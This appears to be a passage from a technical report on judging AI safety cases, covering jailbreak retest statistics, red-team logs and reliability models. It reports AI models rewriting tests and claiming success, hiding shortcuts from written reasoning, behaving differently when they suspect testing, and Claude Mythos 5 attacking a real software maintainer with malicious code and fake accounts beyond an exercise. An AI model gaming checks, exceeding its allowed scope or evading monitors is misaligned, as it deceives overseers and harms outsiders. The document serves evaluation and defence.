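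The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the Welsh team tests 30 new languages with ten rewordings in each, and all 300 requests fail. If the outcome depends mainly on the language, the rewordings add little information, and the true bound is nearer 10% than 1%. The rule also doesn't apply to an adaptive retest, where each attempt builds on the last. For that test, the developer should report how much effort the attackers spent.

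FAR.AI's test in July 2026 is a good case for the rule. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and wrote a program that combines them at random. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They also had an experienced red-teamer put together 500 attacks from the same techniques:

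| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 combinations of techniques puts an upper bound of 0.3% on their rate. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so a rate of 0.3% would mean very roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks, of which an attacker needs only one.

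The bound also holds only for attacks drawn from that generator. On Grok 4.5, the share of universal jailbreaks was 6.3% among the random attacks and 77% among the expert's, although both sets used the same techniques. Real attackers choose their attacks more like the expert did, so the expert's 500 attacks, which also produced nothing against the two stronger models, are probably better evidence than the 1,000 random ones. But one person chose those 500, so the 3/*n* rule doesn't give a bound for them.

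Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Their test therefore resembles a very large held-out test with many families of attack, not an adaptive retest. Human experts who test adaptively have generally got past the defenses. Davies said in his talk that his team at AISI had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, though this had become much harder.

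The automatic grader is another source of doubt because, in a check against human judgements, it missed 23.6% of the answers that people counted as successful jailbreaks. If it missed them evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, and some universal jailbreaks would go uncounted. All the successful jailbreaks in that check came from the weaker models, so the miss rate on the stronger ones is unknown.

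In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI also estimates that finding a universal jailbreak in either of the stronger models would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. This estimate relies on the same rule. If at most 3 in 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who picks at random has to try at least 333 on average. An attacker who picks well, or gets lucky, could pay much less. FAR.AI says that the result is "not a certificate of safety" and that it held some attacks back.

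A developer that cites the 0.3% figure in a safety case should give the generator, the model version and the 75% threshold with it. It should also say whether it has since trained its safeguards on the published techniques, because new samples from the generator would then no longer be a held-out test.

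## Fixes that hide an unsafe behaviour

The failures discussed so far involve an attacker who wants something that the safeguards should block. Even without an attacker, a model may deceive its user, sabotage its own work, or pass a test without doing the task. These behaviours are harder to retest than jailbreaks, where the red team can check the answer for forbidden content. The model may act differently when it recognises a test, and testers often rely on its own account of what it did.

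### Three possible results

Suppose a coding assistant that can't get a program to pass its tests sometimes rewrites the tests and reports success. The developer notices because the assistant admits it in its written reasoning, the working that many models write out before they answer or act. The developer trains against the behaviour, and the admissions stop. Any of three things may have happened:

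| Result of the fix | In the developer's test projects | In customers' projects |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is gone | Reports that the program fails | Reports that the program fails |
| It occurs only where nobody tested | Reports that the program fails | Rewrites the tests |
| It occurs without disclosure | Rewrites the tests and doesn't mention it | Rewrites the tests and doesn't mention it |

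A developer who counts admissions in the test projects gets zero in every row. Comparing the test files before and after each run would expose undisclosed rewriting, but not rewriting that happens only for customers, unless the developer also checks customers' projects or very similar ones. A single fix can also produce a mixture of these results.

### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Google measured a fall in how often the model disclosed its shortcuts, but no fall in how often it took them. Nobody was trying to patch an unsafe behaviour. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

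*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report on the model. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. If the 26% rise roughly reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Openly discussed shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about the shortcuts it discussed, and very little from discussing fewer of them. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused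 the drop, though the comparison covers only two runs.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers deliberately penalised a model's written reasoning. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), the model cheated less but didn't stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning. The penalty therefore removed the easiest way to find the cheating that remained. In the same research, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

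Written reasoning can be incomplete even when nobody has penalised it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) added hints to test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The same article also reports a later finding by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it, so the figures may overstate how misleading the reasoning was. They are still a reason not to treat a lack of admissions as proof of good conduct.

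### Replays of the Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise, with internet access on, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

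In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI without internet access. They started at the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, using the summary of earlier work that it relies on during long tasks. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating realistic responses to its actions, or stopped and asked it about the maintainer.

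With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 more often than not said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. Even when the summary also contained a section titled "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. A developer who checked a fix by asking the model whether such an attack was acceptable would have got the right answer, even though the model went on to attack.

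The model's reasoning often contained bad arguments that the maintainer was part of the simulation. One was that the project included a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many real developers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help to complete tasks, but they didn't have the information about Anthropic's training that they needed to test this.

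Bad arguments of this kind can defeat a monitor even when the harmful action is in the record, because the action is falsely described. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident because the reasoning made the actions look justified.

Other models also continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues compared the answers and behaviour of seven models. Six frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript showed a wider gap between Mythos 5 and the rest. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

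AISI then built 100 new simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the problem went beyond this one incident. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the test was whether the model would attack an outsider to reach it:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
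| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is weak evidence of good conduct, since the model held back mainly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same tendency might succeed, and AISI thinks this may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attacked more often.

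GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in the new exercises, but both frequently continued one in the replays. The two tests aren't equivalent, because the replays began with an attack already under way, and preparing to attack was enough to count as continuing. Developers still need to know that a model that rarely starts an attack may carry on with one it finds in its own notes.

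### Awareness of being tested

AISI declined to conclude that a successful repair caused the drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, because the newer Anthropic models also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). A model that behaves well because it suspects such a test may behave badly when it doesn't, yet its test results would look the same as those of a model that has lost the tendency to behave badly.

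Two kinds of suspicion complicate these results, probably by biasing them in opposite directions. If a model concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so the test overstates the danger in real use. The test understates that danger if the model holds back, as it may when it concludes that someone is testing its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret.

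Dismissing a failure because the model thought it was in a simulation would be a mistake. Mythos 5 often concluded, on bad evidence, that a real person was part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

Stated awareness is also an unreliable measure of actual awareness. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when AISI asked afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Some of those answers may be guesses prompted by the question, but the model could evidently recognise more than it wrote down. So a newer model that voices suspicion less often may be less suspicious, or may only be less likely to write its suspicions down.

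XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the newer models' improvement. Both may have contributed. Separating their effects requires changing the model's awareness while keeping the task the same.

### Training against covert actions

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train models out of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. The models learned written principles against such actions and practised reasoning about those principles before acting. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13%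 to 0.4%.

A fall that large on unfamiliar tasks suggests that the training did more than suppress a few known examples. But the models often wrote that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to make models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made them less aware. The researchers concluded that this awareness might account for part of the improvement. Penalising the covert actions that researchers detect could also teach a model to be covert more carefully.

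### Checks a developer can run

Before training a fix, the developer can set aside whole types of task for testing it later. For the coding assistant, these might include unfamiliar programming languages, much longer projects and tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Impossible tasks matter because Mythos 5 turned to the real project only after its first attempts at the exercise had failed. Some tests should also start halfway through a task, with the bad behaviour already in the assistant's notes, because the replays revealed conduct that mostly did not show up in fresh exercises.

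Tests should resemble real use as closely as possible. Exame reports that in a November 2026 study by OpenAI, six models expressed suspicion that they were being tested in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one way to make tests more realistic. With users' permission, the company takes past conversations with an older model and has the new model rewrite the last answer. A program then labels the new answers. When OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 redo its own conversations, the simulated rates of forbidden content typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2.

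For GPT-5.6 Sol, this method predicted a rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, far too small a change to detect with a few hundred staged tests. But rewriting a single answer can't reproduce a long task, because each action changes what the model sees next. For agents, a developer can replay real sessions with simulated tools, as AISI did. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took a related approach to sabotage. They tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and confirmed no cases of sabotaged safety research.

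In any setting, the developer should report how often the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and give a separate failure rate for the runs in which it didn't. If failures are concentrated in those runs, the overall rate is probably too optimistic. If they aren't, the result is less informative, because a model can be suspicious without writing it down.

At least one measure of the unsafe behaviour should play no part in the fix. For the coding assistant, a program can compare the test files before and after each task, whatever the model writes in its reasoning. If the developer has already trained against that comparison, they need another measure, such as whether the finished program passes a hidden set of tests. Google applies a version of this rule to its monitors. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying it avoids training directly against them so that the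 model's reasoning stays useful for finding misconduct.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning should be paired with one that sees only the model's actions. In one AISI simulation described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain the result, and the earlier OpenAI experiment had the opposite result, so neither kind of monitor is always better. When the two disagree, a person should check what the model did.

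## Judging what a run of fixes shows

After a year of red-teaming, a developer may have a log of a dozen findings, each repaired and retested. The developer can call this progress because every fix removed a real problem, while a critic can call it evidence of a defect that no fix has reached, because the testers kept finding more problems. The number of fixes can't show who is right. Other facts could, such as how many hours of testing each finding took, but they are easy to leave out of a log.

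### Four signs of a systematic defect

A systematic defect is a weakness that keeps producing findings because the repairs don't touch it. Four signs suggest that a system has one:

- Testers find new jailbreaks in a family that the developer has already repaired.
- The effort per finding stays level or falls. Working repairs should leave fewer jailbreaks to find, so each new one should take longer.
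- The same safeguard layer fails each time.
- The fixes share no stated cause. The log gives a separate explanation for each finding, or none at all.

Here is an invented log that shows all four:

| Finding | Tester hours since the last one | Family | Weakest layer in follow-up tests | Cause in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Less widely used languages | Request classifier | Too little Welsh in the training data |
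| 2 | 36 | Disguised text | Request classifier | Unknown |
| 3 | 45 | Roleplay | Request classifier | Unusual story format |
| 4 | 33 | Less widely used languages | Request classifier | Too little Basque in the training data |
| 5 | 38 | Disguised text | Request classifier | Unknown |

Findings 4 and 5 belong to families the developer had already repaired, and they took about as long to find as the earlier ones. Nobody has proposed a cause that covers more than one finding. One possible cause is that the classifier detects forbidden requests only in plain English. The team could check this with the shared-weakness test, by looking for a single change that stops all five attacks without being tailored to any of them.

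Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A new jailbreak in a repaired family may fall outside what the developer expected the repair to cover, which a dated prediction would show. Or the repair may have worked until a later update undid it, as happened with two of the software flaws Stone counted. In that case the developer needs better regression tests, which replay old attacks on every new version.

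Effort per finding can fall because the testers improve. OpenAI works with some of the same outside red teams on successive launches, and notes that many of their members build up knowledge and techniques over time. To tell whether the testers got better or the system got worse, a developer can keep last year's version and have today's testers attack both. If they need two hours per finding on the old version and ten on the new one, the system has improved, even if last year's testers also needed ten hours on the old one.

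To spot a weak layer, the team also has to record each layer's verdict on failed attempts. A successful jailbreak has got past every layer, so successes alone can't show which one is weak. In the Welsh case, for example, the French requests got past the classifier but not the model.

Recurrence is probably the most telling of the four signs, since it contradicts the claim that the family is fixed. The lack of a stated shared cause is the weakest, because the findings may be unrelated, or the developer may know the cause and not want to publish it.

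### Whether findings are slowing down

Reliability engineers often need to know whether failures are becoming rarer. One simple model they use is

*N*(*t*) = *λt*ᵝ

where *t* is the number of tester hours so far and *N*(*t*) is the number of findings to expect by then. The constant *λ* sets the overall scale, and *β* gives the trend. Findings arrive at a steady rate if *β* is 1, slow down if it is below 1, and speed up if it is above 1. Doubling the hours multiplies the expected number of findings by 2ᵝ. With *β* = 0.5, for example, a team that found ten jailbreaks in its first 100 hours should have about 14 after 200.

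Suppose two red teams spend 200 hours each on two different assistants, and the developers repair every jailbreak as it comes in. Both teams find five:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of each finding | 5, 15, 40, 90, 180 | 35, 80, 118, 155, 190 |
| Estimate of *β* | 0.57 | 1.43 |
| 95% interval for *β* | 0.18 to 1.16 | 0.46 to 2.93 |
| Estimated rate at hour 200 | One finding per 70 hours | One finding per 28 hours |

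Each finding contributes ln(*T*/*t*), where *T* is the total hours and *t* is the hour of the finding, and the estimate of *β* is the number of findings divided by the sum of these logarithms. Team A's first finding contributes ln(200/5), or 3.69, and all five add up to 8.79, so *β* is 5/8.79, or 0.57. Early findings contribute large logarithms, so a record with most of its findings near the start gives a low *β*.

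Neither team's record rules out a steady rate, because both intervals include 1, although Team A's findings seem to be slowing down and Team B's do not. Even if *β* were the same for both teams, their estimates would differ by this much about one time in six. With five findings, the interval runs from roughly a third of the estimate to twice it. If the estimates stayed the same as more findings came in, Team A would need nine findings before its interval excluded 1, and Team B about 36.

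The developers can still act on these estimates. Team B's record is a good reason to look for a shared cause now rather than wait for 36 jailbreaks to be sure. Team A's record is too limited for a safety case to cite as evidence that jailbreaks are running out. Even if Team A's estimate is right and jailbreaks are slowing down, the next 200 hours should still produce two or three more.

A slowdown in new findings doesn't prove that the fixes worked. Testers usually try their best ideas first, so findings would probably slow down even on an assistant that nobody repaired. The developer can check by having a second group of testers attack an unpatched copy for the same number of hours. If that group's findings slow down just as much, the repairs explain little of the slowdown.

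Using tester hours instead of calendar dates makes a large difference. A company that doubles its red team in March may see twice as many findings in April, even though the assistant hasn't changed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) gives a real example from self-driving cars in California. Counting disengagements, in which a car leaves self-driving mode, per 1,000 miles instead of in total changes both the level and the trend. The paper argues that engineers can apply the same family of models to AI agents once someone has collected the field records, so using these models on jailbreaks is still largely a proposal.

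*Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) reviews eight classic growth models for software and notes that this kind of model describes reliability that grows and never falls. In one of them, a program starts with *K* defects, and the rate at which defects are discovered is proportional to the number left. If *K* is 10, the rate in the model halves after five fixes, even if the developer made them badly. Because such a model assumes improvement, a developer who fits it to a log of jailbreaks will see improvement almost regardless of what the log contains.

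AI systems don't always improve from one repair to the next. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly attacked and retrained an image-recognition program, and its accuracy could fall before it recovered. The model *N*(*t*) = *λt*ᵝ can describe a system that is getting worse, because *β* can be above 1, which means that failures become more frequent over time.

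### Families nobody has found yet

A developer that has repaired seven families of jailbreak will want to know how many others exist. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited number of sightings. If they have seen many species only once, they have probably missed others.

The statistician Anne Chao turned this idea into a formula in 1984, and *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (2020) studies how it behaves. The usual version, Chao1, is

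estimated total = families seen + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

where *f*₁ is the number of families seen exactly once and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. *STADS* (2018) applies this way of thinking to software testing, with program behaviours in place of species.

Suppose a red team has 12 findings in seven families. Four families have one finding each, two have two, and one has four. The estimated total is 7 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 11 families, so about four are still missing. A related rule estimates the chance that the next finding belongs to a new family as *f*₁ divided by the number of findings, which is 4/12, or one in three. A reviewer who reads "seven families found, all seven repaired" should consider both numbers when judging that claim.

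Chao1 estimates a lower bound, because families that are rare enough do not appear in the data. The estimate is also rough with so few findings. A variant that corrects for small samples gives 9 instead of 11.

The estimate also depends heavily on how the team groups its findings into families. If a reviewer decides that two of the families seen once are the same family, the total falls to six, of which two have one finding each and three have two. The estimate then drops from 11 to below 7. The team should therefore decide what counts as a family before calculating the estimate, preferably by asking which attacks a single repair would stop.

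The formula only makes sense for findings from one unchanged version of the system. If the developer successfully repairs each family as soon as its first example turns up, no family can appear twice, so *f*₂ is zero and the basic formula divides by zero. The corrected version gives 28 families for seven findings in seven families, but only because the repairs prevented repeats. Releasing a new model halfway through is also a problem, because the two models may have different weaknesses.

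A developer that wants this estimate should freeze a copy of the system and have several testers work on it without seeing each other's results. It also has to pay for repeat findings, because testers who earn a bounty only for new families of jailbreak will stop reporting familiar ones, which makes those families look rarer than they are. Even then, the estimate covers only families that these testers could find.

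### How many attacks each fix removes

The growth model treats every fix alike, but a point fix removes one attack and a wider repair may remove hundreds. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out how much difference this makes. They divide the possible attacks into patch regions, families of attacks that one repair can stop.

Suppose 1,000 attacks work on an assistant, and the red team draws one at random each time, with every attack equally likely. If each fix stops only the attack drawn, the first draw is certain to find something new. When 500 attacks remain, a new finding takes two draws on average, because half the draws land on attacks that no longer work. When one attack remains, finding it takes 1,000 draws on average. Clearing everything therefore takes

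1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 draws.

Now suppose that the attacks fall into 20 families of 50, and that each fix stops a whole family. The same reasoning applies to 20 families instead of 1,000 attacks:

20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 72 draws.

The two kinds of repair also produce different logs. If the developer makes point fixes, a red team would have about 70 findings after 72 draws, and 93% of draws would still succeed. With family-wide repairs, it would have 19 or 20 findings, and only about 2.5% of draws would still succeed. So if nearly every attempt in a log keeps finding something, each fix is probably removing only a tiny part of the problem.

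In practice, some families are harder to find than others. If one of the 20 turned up in only one draw in 1,000, finding it would take 1,000 draws on average, even if it contained many attacks. Repairs can also fail. If each repair clears its family only half the time, the average number of draws needed doubles from 72 to 144, as long as failed repairs do no damage elsewhere.

The conclusion that everything eventually gets fixed rests on assumptions that a reviewer can check one by one:

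- Every working attack keeps some chance of discovery. A red team that writes only in English gives Welsh attacks no chance at all, however many hours it works.
- Reported attacks get repairs that really stop them.
- Later updates don't undo earlier repairs. Majumdar and Chavan point out that a regression test can stay in a database after the defence has started failing it again.
- The set of possible attacks is finite and stays the same.

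The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because new tools and longer conversations allow attacks that were impossible before. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set of attacks keeps growing, the developer can eventually stop each particular attack and yet, at every moment, some attack still works. Their argument allows endless updates, so it doesn't conflict with Vassilev's proof, which concerns a fixed set of guardrails.

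The work can still be useful when the red team keeps finding flaws. The second half of the paper describes a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a level of effort and the attacker then responds. Both are racing to find the same flaw. If the red team finds flaws at twice the attacker's rate, the attacker finds a flaw first one time in three. If a repair then takes 30 days on average, the expected exposure is ten days per flaw. Halving the repair time cuts this to five days, although the attacker still finds the flaw first just as often. Faster repair also gives the attacker less reason to search, and the attacker stops altogether once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate is high enough relative to the value and cost of an attack.

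Even if red-teamers aren't finding failures any more slowly, a developer might still be reducing harm by fixing each one faster, unless a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

### Whether patching uses up the flaws

In most of these models, a system has a fixed set of flaws that testing gradually depletes. Software security researchers have argued over whether this happens in practice.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla used public records of security flaws to check whether people found fewer flaws in a program as it aged, as they should if patching were using them up. He found no clear decline and couldn't rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant for long periods. If it does, each patch removes too small a share of the flaws to hinder attackers much.

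Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, and worked out when each reported flaw had entered the code. About 62% of the flaws were already there when the study period began. People reported these old flaws less often over time, and the statistical evidence for this was strong. The decline was slow, though, with the median old flaw lasting at least 2.6 years.

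The two results conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla's data didn't show that the rate was constant, only that a constant rate couldn't be ruled out, and the same is true of Team A's five findings. Ozment and Schechter's test was cleaner because they separated old code from new. When all flaws are counted together, flaws added by new code can hide a decline in the old code. Their evidence is better on the narrow question of whether patching can use up the flaws in code that otherwise stays the same. But they studied OpenBSD, which may be a favourable case, and most software changes faster.

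*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) includes this refilling in its model. Frequent releases, updates to borrowed components and gradual changes in settings all add new flaws. The paper treats repair as a queue, which stays under control only if findings arrive more slowly, on average, than the team can deal with them. A team that repairs four findings a month while five arrive falls further behind each month, even if every repair is perfect.

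AI developers replace or retrain their models every few months, so their situation is probably closer to this picture than to OpenBSD's. They can still use Ozment and Schechter's method by trying each new jailbreak on stored earlier versions. If it works on last year's version, it exploits an old weakness that a year of testing missed. If it doesn't, a later change may have introduced the weakness, or last year's model may not be capable enough to follow the prompt. If most of the logged weaknesses are old, developers need a better search. If most are new, they need more testing before each release.

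### The record of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, describe a run of findings and fixes in cybersecurity. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem.

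GPT-5.6 followed in July 2026. AISI tested it in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response to each set of findings. In every round up to the card's publication, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

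These findings matter for OpenAI's safety argument. The company worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of steps, and needing a new jailbreak at each step would make it far more expensive. A universal jailbreak removes that expense. OpenAI has other defences, such as account bans, so the whole argument need not fail.

Two of the four signs are fairly clear in this record. The first is recurrence, since AISI kept finding the same type of jailbreak after each round of fixes and expected to find more. OpenAI hasn't published which families these jailbreaks belonged to, so an outsider can't tell whether the fixes failed within one family or AISI moved on to a new one each time. The second is effort, which shows no obvious increase from the six hours it took to jailbreak GPT-5.5.

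According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had previously risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The published record shows no comparable increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6.

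The hours AISI spent on GPT-5.6 probably understate how long an outsider would need to get past its safeguards. The testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the written reasoning of the program that checks for misuse, and they could see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. This access helps testers find weaknesses, but ordinary attackers have none of it. OpenAI doesn't describe AISI's access to GPT-5.5 in the same detail, so the comparison between the two models is also uncertain.

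OpenAI's own search gave a more favourable result. The company spent over 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips looking for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, about the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after further repairs. The repairs therefore stopped one strong attack. But OpenAI had used that attack to guide the repairs, so the 0% is much like the assistant refusing the original Welsh request, and it can't show that AISI's next jailbreak would fail.

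Whether one layer was to blame is harder to judge. OpenAI has published results for a fixed set of jailbreaks aimed at the model alone, without the surrounding classifiers. They include GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks the model withstood | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| High-risk biology jailbreaks the model withstood | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
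| Severe violence jailbreaks the model withstood | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| AISI's universal cyber jailbreaks | One, in six hours | Some in every round, often within hours | No AISI round listed |

The model's own resistance to cyber jailbreaks barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI had focused on the system around the model, adding classifiers that read the model's internal state. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that it then invested more in the model layer, using new training techniques. Resistance rose sharply in all three areas in the table. This looks more like a wider repair than a set of individual fixes, though the evidence would be stronger if the test attacks had played no part in the training.

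A weak model layer can't be the whole explanation, because AISI's jailbreaks also got past the classifiers and the program that checks for misuse. On deliberately difficult examples, that checking system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material but only 80.6% of the cyber material, so the outer layer may have had its own weakness on cyber.

The outer layer also outlasts individual models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August update to the models in ChatGPT, which kept the July safeguards. The share of disallowed cyber requests that GPT-5.6 Sol handled safely rose from 98.1% to 99.9% on data from real use and fell from 99.8% to 98.2% on synthetic data. Those scores measure the model rather than the layer around it, so they don't show whether AISI's kind of jailbreak still worked. OpenAI then reused the GPT-5.6 safeguards for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Any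 weakness still in that layer carried over to them, although both models on their own resist jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI hasn't published a cause for AISI's findings. It has a good reason, since explaining why a jailbreak works could help people build another. It says its internal safeguards report contains details that would be unsafe to publish. A reviewer with access to that report should look for a cause that explains several rounds of findings and has led to a prediction that someone has tested.

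On balance, the record up to July 2026 points towards a systematic defect, but this judgement is tentative without the families and hours for each round. The evidence for Astra is better. OpenAI replayed old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of known attacks, and none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. New searches did find more jailbreaks that got help with writing exploits, and OpenAI made more repairs. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, whereas OpenAI had to repair what four private organisations found in GPT-5.6. But the criteria changed between the two launches, so going from some findings to none is weaker evidence than it sounds.

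The largest gap is that OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra doesn't include a round by AISI, whose testers had got through GPT-5.6's safeguards every time. If the same testers attacked Astra with the same access and needed weeks instead of hours, that would be better evidence of progress than any score in the table.

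## Detecting a safety case fitted to past findings

A reviewer of a safety case rarely watches the red team work. The reviewer has only a document with claims, evidence and perhaps a log of findings, and must judge whether the argument supports a claim about attacks nobody has tried or only about the attacks in the log.

### How evidence grows without supporting the claim

Suppose the company with the chat assistant has had twelve findings in a year. After each one, it patched the assistant and added two passed tests to the safety case, one using the original attack and one using close variants. The refusal subclaim started with one piece of evidence, the 2,000 failed attempts, and now has 25 pieces. The subclaim still covers every wording anyone might try, and the inference from the evidence to the subclaim hasn't changed.

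For each new test, the reviewer can ask whether a pass would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* used this question to weigh evidence. A patched attack will nearly always fail its retest, whether or not the assistant refuses other attacks. Suppose the chance of a pass is 99% if the claim is true (graders make occasional mistakes) and 97% if it is false. Each pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. All 24 passes together multiply the odds by about 1.6, assuming the tests are independent, which favours the claim.

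Suppose the assistant passes a test with an unfamiliar family of attack, which it would pass 99% of the time if the claim were true but only half the time if it were false. That pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 2, more than the other 24 combined. The percentages are invented, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case published no such numbers because they found them too subjective. But the pass would still outweigh the other 24 for any plausible values, as long as a patch almost guarantees that the assistant passes the retest.

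The 24 tests are still useful as regression tests. The mistake is to count them as support for the general claim.

### Five signs and how to check them

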